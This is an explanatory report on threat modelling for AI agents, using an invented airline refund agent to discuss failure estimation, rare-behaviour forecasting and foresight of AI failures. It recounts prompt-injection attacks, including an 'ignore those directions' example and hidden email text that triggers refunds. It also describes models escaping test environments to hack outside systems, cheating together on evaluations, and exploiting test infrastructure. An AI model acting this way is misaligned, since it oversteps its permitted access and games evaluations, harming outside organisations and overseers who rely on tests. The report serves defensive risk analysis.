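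Later research has been more cautious. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs in fuzzing. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true number of reachable elements in a large real program. It proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs where that number is known, and checking whether an estimate for a real program changes when researchers group the data into hourly instead of 15-minute intervals.

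AI developers look at test results repeatedly and stop when the results seem good enough, which makes an ordinary 95% limit less reliable. Such a limit has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it is calculated. If a developer made ten independent checks, the chance that at least one limit would be wrong is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Repeated checks of a growing set of results aren't independent, so the chance would be lower than that, but still above 5%.

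Li, Hays and colleagues developed an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than an uncorrected one. They also extended the method to tests whose tasks differ from those in deployment, and to failures that a language model labels imperfectly.

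Their guarantee still requires a fixed mix of tasks in deployment. In their model, the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues. In practice, it could rise if fixing one failure introduced a new one, or if users gave the agent harder tasks after its release.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) makes a related estimate for machine learning systems in use. It estimates the share of situations for which a system has too few examples to be reliable, including those for which it has none. For instance, the airline's agent might have seen two bookings that combined a refund with a name change, which is hardly enough to know how it handles them. Both works use data from tests or deployment, where someone can count the sessions without failures, whereas incident databases don't record those sessions.

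### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a team can name the failure it fears, it can learn something even from tests in which the failure never happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. An attack that fails once might succeed on one attempt in a thousand. Their method has four steps:

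1. Collect a sample of queries that resemble those the model will get in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line to a transformed version of them, plotted against how rare such queries are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

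In the transformed version, a straight line means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented example for hidden instructions sent to the airline's agent shows what this can mean:

| Number of attack emails | Success rate of the most dangerous email |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 100 |
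| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

If the airline sent each of the 1,000 test emails once, it might well see no successful attack. Based on the forecast, though, a much larger campaign would probably include an email that works about a third of the time.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on attempts to get the company's models to produce instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe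 model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Many queries that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If each of 500,000 queries had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be over 99%.

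Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. They did not test the longer extrapolation that a service with billions of queries would require, or study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. For the airline, the method would work best for threats already in its tables, since someone has to specify a behaviour before measuring its probability.

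### Rare failures with very large losses

Even a good estimate of how often new failures occur says little about how much they will cost. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the loss makes an incident ten times as rare:

| Loss per incident | Share of incidents | Expected number in 200 incidents | Contribution to the average loss |
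|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | 180 | $90 |
| $1,000 | 9% | 18 | $90 |
| $10,000 | 0.9% | 1.8 | $90 |
| $100,000 | 0.09% | 0.18 | $90 |
| $1 million | 0.009% | 0.018 | $90 |

The true average is about $450. But roughly four out of five records of 200 incidents would contain no loss of $100,000 or more, and their averages would typically be about $270. If even larger losses were possible, each further row would add another $90 to the true average, but a record of 200 incidents would almost certainly contain no losses that large.

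The airline can address part of this problem without statistics, because its $300 limit keeps any single refund made without approval out of the expensive rows, whatever causes the failure. No similar limit applies to the losses from a leak of passengers' data.

### Events that would leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record is even less complete for the worst catastrophes, because observers can't find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. Similarly, the military could not inspect Wald's missing planes.

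Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption that humans would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption, 550 planets still have observers. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' histories. If the eruption were always fatal, no surviving planet would have one in its history. For events of that kind, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

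The paper applies the argument mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, for which scientists rely on traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias. For instance, astronomers can look directly for asteroids near Earth instead of only counting old craters. The paper lists AI among the human-made risks but notes that deep history usually provides little evidence about those.

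Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that long survival is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare. Suppose Earth's record shows one survived eruption in eleven periods. A planet with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period would survive that long only about 0.14% of the time, compared with about 39% for a planet with a one-in-eleven chance. Survival alone strongly favours the lower chance. The one eruption counts somewhat in favour of the higher chance, but the complete record is still about 72 times as likely under the lower one. On this view, the observed frequency of eruptions in a long record is a good estimate of their probability.

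To show that the observer's survival makes no difference to the estimate, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can estimate the chance of an eruption from Earth's history in the ordinary way. A human with the same facts has no reason to reach a different estimate, even though only the Martian could have lived to record a fatal eruption.

The argument seems convincing for this example, though Thomas acknowledges that part of it rests on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* separately objects that the effect appears only with a very specific choice of which observers to count. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the effect against several objections, including one based on the idea that a person's existence is evidence for a universe with more observers. It argues that Earth's climate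 may have stayed habitable by luck and could be more fragile than its history suggests.

Researchers also disagree about how to correct for the effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, argue that if catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they conclude that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that Earth's age generally doesn't support any conclusion about the rate. Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary because Earth's survival already supports a low rate.

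For AI, the short record is a bigger problem than the anthropic shadow. Suppose powerful AI systems were in use for ten years without a catastrophe. Even if the annual chance of catastrophe had stayed constant and survival caused no bias, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 30% a year. The chance would probably have changed, too, since the systems in the tenth year would have abilities that those in the first year lacked.

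## Which AI failures were foreseen, and by whom

Catalogues are supposed to identify the failures missing from a record, which statistical estimates can't do. Several failures familiar in 2026 appeared on lists years earlier. Whether those lists gave useful warning depends on their dates and wording, and it is easy to judge both too generously once the failure has happened.

### A fair test of foresight

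A warning should meet three conditions before it counts as foresight:

1. Someone described the failure before the first recorded incident.
2. The description came early enough for people to act on it.
3. It was specific enough to suggest a countermeasure.

Suppose hidden text in an email makes the airline's agent pay a false refund. Afterwards, people could point to any of these warnings as a prediction:

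| Earlier warning | What would have proved it wrong | What the airline could have done about it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI may cause financial harm" | Almost nothing | Nothing in particular |
| "Outsiders may manipulate AI agents" | Years of use without a single case | Limit the agent's powers in general |
| "Text in a customer's email could make the agent pay a refund" | A series of test emails that all fail | Have ordinary software check every refund |

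In hindsight, broad warnings get more credit than they deserve. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A reader who knows about the false refund will see it in the phrase "manipulate AI agents", but someone who read the phrase before it happened could have imagined many other incidents.

The dates can also mislead, because the first recorded incident may come long after the first real one, which makes a warning seem further ahead of the failure than it was. A private warning may help only the company that receives it.

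### A forecast from 2022

The best forecasts for this purpose state which failures have not happened yet. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 risks, labelling some "observed" and ten "anticipated", meaning likely enough to deserve attention but not yet seen in language models. The researchers, all at DeepMind, held workshops to imagine what could go wrong and then searched the literature for gaps. They published the paper in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

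The table compares five of the ten anticipated risks with the record up to 2026.

| Anticipated risk | What has happened since | How specific the forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Help with code for cyberattacks | At least 289 recorded attacks in which the attackers used AI | It named malware that changes its features to avoid detection |
| More effective scams | Fraud was the goal in 18% of 191 misuse cases from 2023 and early 2024 | It named personalised emails and long exchanges with a victim, but not cloned voices |
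| Too much trust in human-like chatbots | Deaths and lawsuits | It named unsafe reliance, but not self-harm |
| Inference of private traits from what people write | Researchers have shown that it works, but victims would rarely notice | It named traits such as religion and sexual orientation |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Incident databases can't show it, because it has no single date or event | It named customer service as an example |

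The forecasts about cyberattacks and scams were right, but few experts in 2022 would have disagreed with them. In a more interesting forecast about jobs, Weidinger and colleagues thought that customer-service workers might spend more of their time on the monotonous task of checking a model's output, at a faster pace and with less autonomy. That is specific enough to suggest a countermeasure, such as limiting how many refunds proposed by an AI agent one employee approves in an hour.

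The paper gives less guidance on most of the ten. It discusses countermeasures under each observed risk but describes the anticipated risks in less detail, so a team preparing for them would have had to work out most of the measures itself.

A fair score must also count the list's omissions, which include prompt injection and inputs altered to fool a model. Weidinger and colleagues also deliberately excluded chatbots for psychotherapy, models that combine language with images, and the dangers of much more capable AI. These were reasonable limits for one paper, but a company that used it as its only catalogue of risks in 2022 would have had no heading for an agent that breaks out of a test environment.

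### Prompt injection

The AI safety start-up Preamble sent OpenAI the first report of prompt injection in GPT-3 on May 3, 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the report private until September 22.

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside publicly posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a mocking phrase instead. GPT-3 followed it, even when the original directions warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) described the examples the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text from an untrusted source runs as a database command.

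The first recorded incident followed on September 15, when Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot promoting remote jobs and made it repeat phrases of their choice (AI Incident Database, *Incident 352*). Hundreds of people tried it and the bot soon shut down, according to a news report in the database.

OpenAI therefore had 135 days' warning, while the bot's operator had four days from Goodside's examples, or slightly longer if it had noticed a paper that Preamble published that month. The public warning may have brought the incident forward, because it told people exactly what to type. Early secrecy also had a drawback. Weidinger and colleagues published their list seven weeks after Preamble's private report, and people who compile such lists can't include a flaw that only the vendor knows about.

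A little later, in February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, the version that threatens the airline, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read. This was more than two years before EchoLeak was disclosed.

Catalogues listed prompt injection after the first incident but well before the expensive ones. OWASP put it first on its list in August 2023, almost eleven months after the attack on the jobs bot, which only embarrassed the bot's operator. MITRE added it to ATLAS later that year. The Morse code message that cost a trading bot's owner $200,000 entered the AIID in mid-2026, nearly three years after OWASP's list. OWASP did not foresee prompt injection, but anyone who built a bot with access to money in 2025 could have read about it.

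Goodside's examples showed that giving the model an extra instruction was not enough. The warnings therefore suggested limiting what the model can do, which is only a partial defense. The airline's check on refunds (T2) is one such limit.

### Inputs altered to fool a model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, a sound or a text, designed to make a model give a wrong output. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for people to see could make an image classifier mislabel images. Thousands of papers followed, and in October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations included such attacks in the catalogue that became ATLAS.

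Criminals seem to have made little use of mathematically elaborate attacks. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on these attacks while real attackers used simple ones. They looked at phishing pages that an image-based detector had trouble with and found tricks such as cropping company logos or blurring them, which takes no knowledge of how the detector works.

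That evidence is old by the standards of AI, but Pustozerova and colleagues still found few documented attacks in 2026, and altered inputs were rare among the 133 incidents from 2025. Neither result rules out attacks that nobody noticed. If someone had calculated a change that let a fraudulent payment past a bank's detector, the bank might have taken it for an ordinary detection error.

Whether evasion was foreseen also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Spammers were misspelling words to get past filters before most of this research began, and the attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system also fooled a model. If both count as evasion, the threat is common and the research came late. Under a narrower definition that includes only calculated perturbations, researchers have been warning for more than ten years about attacks that have rarely happened outside their own experiments.

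Acting on a warning that does not come true still takes time and money. Companies can train a model on altered examples to make it more resistant, but this adds expense and may make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A passenger who wants a refund on medical grounds is much more likely to attach a forged doctor's note than an image with carefully calculated pixels. The airline could check with the clinic, which would cost less than the training and would catch the forgery and most altered images.

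### Chatbots and self-harm

People have worried about emotional attachment to chatbots since the early days of the technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and argued in a 1976 book that computers should not replace therapists. But his objection was moral and very general, so a company offering a chatbot anyway would have learned little from it about which safeguards to build.

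A much more specific warning came in October 2020, when medical practitioners tested a GPT-3 chatbot by posing as a patient and asking whether they should kill themselves. It answered that it thought they should. Weidinger and colleagues cite this test as evidence of an observed risk, under false information in medicine and law. They suggest that developers could block answers on sensitive subjects, for example by returning a blank response.

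That measure would have prevented the answer in the test. It would have helped much less in a conversation that lasts for months, and silence could harm someone in a crisis. Weidinger and colleagues came closer to the later cases when they warned, among the anticipated risks, that people might credit a chatbot with empathy and rely on it when that was unsafe, but they did not connect this warning with suicide.

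The record of deaths begins soon afterwards:

- In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked with a chatbot on the app Chai for about six weeks.
- In October 2024, the mother of the 14-year-old who had died after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.
- In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death, in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

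The complaints allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the deaths. *Garcia* settled, so no court had to decide those allegations in that case.

Security catalogues were little help in foreseeing that people would become attached to chatbots. The overreliance entry in OWASP's 2023 list was about people who believe wrong answers. Even catalogues of harm usually treat "psychological harm" as one broad category and include little about children, according to Jiao and colleagues.

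Jiao and colleagues classify the 14-year-old's death as a case of overreliance or misleading human-like design, nearly the wording that Weidinger and colleagues had used for their anticipated risk. The match is less impressive because Jiao and colleagues based their categories partly on later work by Weidinger. But their countermeasures come from the details of the case. They recommend testing the safety of whole conversations, letting guardians see what is happening, and requiring that signs of self-harm lead to help from outside the chat.

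The exclusion of psychotherapy chatbots in 2022 was sensible, but it hid a threat because it was based on the assumption that people would use specialised products for psychotherapy. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that healthcare organisations adopted AI cautiously, and people turned to general-purpose chatbots instead. By May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder.

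Companies made their most visible changes after the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The general warning had been available for years, but deaths, press coverage and the threat of damages seem to have done more to change the products.

Neither of the airline's tables includes this threat. An agent that answers 2,000 emails a day, some of them about bereavement fares, will eventually receive one from a person in crisis. The airline could set up its software to pass such messages to a trained employee immediately.

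### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models, which lacked some of the public versions' safeguards, were taking a test of hacking skill and were looking for the answers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. The company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

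Writers on loss of control had described something like this long before. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), to which Weidinger and colleagues refer readers, that a capable system might seek resources and resist limits as a means to almost any goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discussed "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

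OpenAI's case fits both descriptions fairly well. The models sought internet access only to get a good test result, and OpenAI calls them "hyperfocused" on the test.

Anthropic's three incidents are a weaker match. The company saw no sign that a model had a goal of its own, and it considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Someone who had read no theory would have found the problem by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

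In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

OpenAI gave a much more specific warning than Bostrom's. Its system card for the o1 models, a safety report from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration in the test's infrastructure, used it to restart the target and obtained the answer. The model's actions affected no outside company, but they went beyond the intended limits of the test. The report came out 19 months before the earliest of Anthropic's incidents.

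Employees also warned OpenAI, which shows that a company can have the right threat on its list, and staff who are worried about it, and still not act. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the attack. Executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) adds that a group of OpenAI's models began cooperating to cheat in tests in the spring, and that staff did not notice for weeks.

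The security catalogues had some relevant entries. OWASP's list for agents had included "rogue agents" since December 2025, and AICSR reports that MITRE added a technique called "Escape to Host" to ATLAS in February 2026. But a team using ATLAS would ask whether an attacker could escape through its agent, and might not ask whether the agent could escape by itself during a routine test. Strict isolation and live monitoring help in both cases, so the ATLAS entry would have been useful to a team that read it broadly.

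The airline's decision to discard "rogue agents" still looks right, given how little its agent can do, but the airline would need to reconsider it if it gave the agent access to the open internet.

### How one disclosure exposed other incidents

Anthropic did not look for such incidents until OpenAI disclosed its own. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It then notified the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

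Of the four cases, this one shows the benefit of the incident-driven approach most clearly. After one company's failure, another knew exactly what to look for in its own records and had an answer within days. The case also shows how much the reporting filter can hide. Without OpenAI's statement, the April incident might never have entered any record, and the 2024 warnings would have appeared three months further ahead of events than they were.

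Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 400 runs would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the six. Sampling works for fairly common failures, such as the airline's wrong refund answers, but finding very rare and serious behaviour requires searching the complete logs.

Other cases surfaced at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an incident OpenAI had described the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment and posted to GitHub. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and companies may count incidents differently than the AIID does, which had fewer than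 2,000 entries.

### How quickly databases and catalogues caught up

News-based databases can record an event very quickly once it is public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose agent had attacked it. OpenAI identified its models as the attacker on July 21, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated the same day.

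The dates on database entries don't reliably measure delay. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives the date of the attack as July 11, which its editor inferred from Hugging Face's account. Nobody outside the companies could have learned from the case on that day. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September, a month after Anthropic's statement. The OECD has a four-day limit on grouping articles, so this may be a second entry about later coverage rather than a late first entry.

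The AIID entry now has 12 reports, including statements from both companies and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in late September. A team that read the entry only in July would have missed most of the detail.

Organizations have become faster at cataloguing AI failures since 2022. OWASP took eleven months to publish its list for language models after the jobs bot was hijacked, partly because it had to set up the project first. MITRE's report on OpenClaw took about two weeks.

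The table puts the four cases side by side. "Specific warning" means one that described the actual failure closely enough to suggest a countermeasure.

| Case | Earliest specific warning | First recorded incident | Time between them | Catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | May 2022 in private, September 2022 in public | September 2022 | 135 days in private, a few days in public | OWASP, August 2023 |
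| Calculated changes to inputs | 2013, in research | Few known cases outside research | More than ten years so far | Forerunner of ATLAS, October 2020 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | October 2020, in a test | March 2023 | More than two years | Weidinger and colleagues, June 2022, in part |
| Agents that leave a test environment | September 2024, in a test | April 2026, discovered in July | 19 months | OWASP, December 2025, in part |

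In every row, the earliest specific warning came from people who experimented with a working system. Catalogues spread the warnings to a wider audience, and incidents led companies to act on them. However, counting only specific warnings favours experiments. Weizenbaum and Bostrom wrote years before any test, and their work may have influenced what later researchers looked for.

For most teams, when a failure was catalogued matters more than when it was discovered. An airline, for example, will not read every research paper, but it can check an OWASP list. The catalogues listed prompt injection years before the damaging attacks, but the security catalogues never clearly listed self-harm.

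### Why four cases can't give a success rate

Three of these cases are well known because something went wrong, and the case of altered inputs because so much research was followed by so few attacks. Choosing different cases could make either approach look much better or worse. Failures that nobody foresaw are also easy to leave out, because there are no earlier warnings to describe.

In a proper study, researchers could score every item on a dated list of predictions, such as all ten of the anticipated risks from 2022, including those that never came true. They could also draw perhaps 100 incidents at random from a database and search for earlier warnings of each. If 30 had a specific warning, the estimated share of incidents that were foreseen would be 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of failure that reach the database.

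Hindsight would still bias whoever judged the matches. One remedy is to mix the real incidents with equally plausible-sounding invented ones, then ask the judges which incidents each old warning predicted, without telling them which ones happened. A warning that matches the invented incidents as often as the real ones is too broad to count as foresight.

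## Combining incidents, catalogues and analysis of the design

Incidents and catalogues have both missed important failures. Security catalogues never clearly listed self-harm, and no incident database could include an agent's escape from a test environment until one happened. The airline can reduce these gaps by combining the two sources and adding an analysis of its own system:

1. Check the system against a catalogue to get a first list of threats.
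2. Use incidents to correct the order of the list and to add threats that the catalogue lacks.
3. Analyse the system's design for failures that appear in neither source.
4. Merge the results and rank them.
5. Write down which events should lead the team to revise the threat model.

In step 2, a well-documented incident can move a threat up the list, but a lack of incidents should move it down much less, because many failures go unreported. A fixed weight for incident counts, like the 25% in OWASP's 2026 ranking, does not make this distinction.

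### Looking for failures in the design

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for step 3. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described it in a handbook in 2018, and engineers use it for aircraft, railways and cars. It looks for accidents that happen even though no component is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to harm. STPA has four steps:

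1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands control, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The results are the "unsafe control actions".
4. Work out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.

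For the airline, one loss is money and one hazard is that the airline pays a refund it does not owe. In the control structure, the model (C3) sends commands to the refund tool (C6), and the booking system (C5) supplies information about what the customer has paid and received. STPA asks four questions about the command "issue a refund":

| How the command could be unsafe | What it would mean for the airline | Already in a table? |
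|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A passenger does not get a refund that the airline owes | Yes, T5 |
| The agent gives it when it should not | Hidden text triggers a refund | Yes, I2 and T2 |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent issues a second refund before the booking shows the first | No |
| It goes on too long | The agent keeps issuing refunds after employees notice a fault | Yes, I3 |

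The third row is a new threat, D1. To find a scenario for it, the team asks how soon a refund appears in the booking system. Suppose the system updates overnight, and two passengers on the same booking email the airline on the same afternoon. The agent looks up the booking for each email, sees no refund and issues one. Each refund is under $300 and follows the fare rules.

This threat needs no attacker, and every component works as intended. The main countermeasure for T2 is to have ordinary software decide whether a refund is due. That would not help here, because the software would read the same outdated booking. If the airline issues 200 refunds a day, averaging $150 each, and 2% of them lead to a duplicate, it loses $600 a day. The refund tool could prevent this by keeping its own list of refunds and rejecting a second one for the same ticket.

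Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, found a similar failure in the design of a calendar agent. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

The analysis led to two rules that software outside the model can enforce. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. A program called Alloy then checked every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. It quickly found a leak when the rules were absent, but found none once they were added. The check covered a simplified description of the agent, not a working product, and it depends on someone labelling private information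 correctly.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The analysis found technical causes as well as human and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure that delays a shutdown. The paper compared these results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was only a sketch, so the comparison can't show that STPA finds more than another careful method would. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

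In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the sepsis case, the model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood its warnings. They also found scenarios that ordinary STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

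They recommend using existing taxonomies of harm to list the losses in the design analysis, because AI systems can cause many harms that traditional safety engineering leaves out. Mylius suggests using incidents to check whether the scenarios from STPA match what happens in practice.

The most useful numbers come from *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The researchers applied both STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), to an image generator. In FMEA, analysts list how each component or step could fail, then score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

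| Part of the product | Failures from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal, but the lists differ. Both lists include the risk that a filter for non-English text removes new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only the STPA list includes the risk that the safety team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The counts are weak evidence about which method is better, since neither list was meant to be complete and the same person led both analyses.

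Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, found that the two gave similar results for a system that helps cars avoid collisions. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against FMEA and fault trees because both trace harm to the failure of individual parts. They chose STPA and two related methods, which gave complementary findings. They warn that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. It therefore seems more important for the airline to ask the four questions about each command than to follow one method exactly, and it may learn more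 by adding a second analyst than by adding a second method.

### The combined list

The airline's two tables contain 14 threats, some of which overlap. Two threats can sensibly be merged if the same countermeasure would stop both. I4, in which customers talk the agent into forbidden refunds, joins T2 because ordinary software that applies the fare rules would stop both. I6 and T8 stay separate because a limit on emails per sender might stop one person from running up the bill, but not thousands of people who each send one false claim.

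| Rank | Threat | From catalogues | From incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger gets passengers' data | T1 | I1 |
| 2 | Hidden text or persuasion leads to a forbidden refund | T2 | I2, I4 |
| 3 | Two emails lead to two refunds for the same ticket (D1) | No | No |
| 4 | Employees can't stop the agent quickly | No | I3 |
| 5 | The agent states a false rule | T5 | I5 |
| 6 | A customer's text in the complaint notes changes other replies | T3 | No |
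| 7 | A misleading explanation gets a large refund approved | T4 | No |
| 8 | A customer gets staff procedures or a password | T6 | No |
| 9 | A changed model or component alters the agent's behaviour | T7 | No |
| 10 | AI-written claims flood the mailbox | No | I6 |
| 11 | Someone runs up the bill | T8 | No |

Of the 11 threats, three appear in both tables, five appear only in the catalogue-based table, two appear only in the incident-based table, and one (D1) appears in neither.

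Incidents changed the order of the list as well as its length. False rules (T5) ranked below T3 and T4 in the catalogue-based table, but T5 moves up because the Air Canada ruling and the case of Cursor's support agent show that customers rely on such rules. T3 and T4 stay in the same order relative to each other, because the lack of matching incidents is weak evidence about either threat.

### How much a clean record should lower a threat

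The team can calculate how much a lack of reports should change its judgment. Suppose it guesses that customers' text in the complaint notes (T3) will affect someone else's reply twice a year, but employees have reported no cases after three years.

The team can express its guess as a Gamma distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible yearly rates. In Gamma(2, 1), the first number works like a count of events already seen and the second like the number of years of observation. The guess therefore has as much weight as one year of complete records with two events, and its average is 2/1 = 2 events a year.

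If employees report a share p of all events, t years of their reports contain as much information as p × t years of complete records. After k reports in t years, the new estimate is:

expected events per year = (2 + k) / (1 + p × t)

If employees report every event, three years without a report lower the estimate to 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. If they report only one event in five, those three years count as 0.6 years of complete records, and the estimate falls only to 2/1.6 = 1.25.

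| Share of events that employees report | Estimate after no reports | Estimate after one report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One in five | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| One in a hundred | 1.94 | 2.91 |

If employees report only one event in a hundred, three years without a report barely change the estimate. A single report raises it well above 2, because many other events probably went unreported.

The formula is exact, but its inputs may be guesses. The strength of the first judgment matters as much as its average. Gamma(20, 10) also has an average of 2, but it is equivalent to ten years of records, so three years of complete records without an event would lower the average only to 20/13 = 1.54. Gamma(0.5, 0.25) has the same average but is equivalent to only three months of records, so the same three years would lower its average to 0.15. Two people who both expect two events a year could therefore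 disagree by a factor of ten after seeing the same evidence.

The airline can at least measure the reporting rate by creating 20 harmless errors of this kind in replies to test customers and counting how many of them employees report. If they report four, the rate is probably between 6% and 44%, and the estimate after three clean years lies between about 1.7 and 0.9 events a year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving no estimate if the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. The share of events recorded in public databases may well be that uncertain.

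Like the rule of three, the formula also assumes that future years will resemble past ones.

### When to revise the threat model

A threat model describes a system at one point in time, and an AI agent can change within weeks. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recommend updating the analysis after major changes to the system, unexpected failures and near misses. For the airline, these events should lead to a revision:

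| Event | What the team should check | Example |
|---|---|---|
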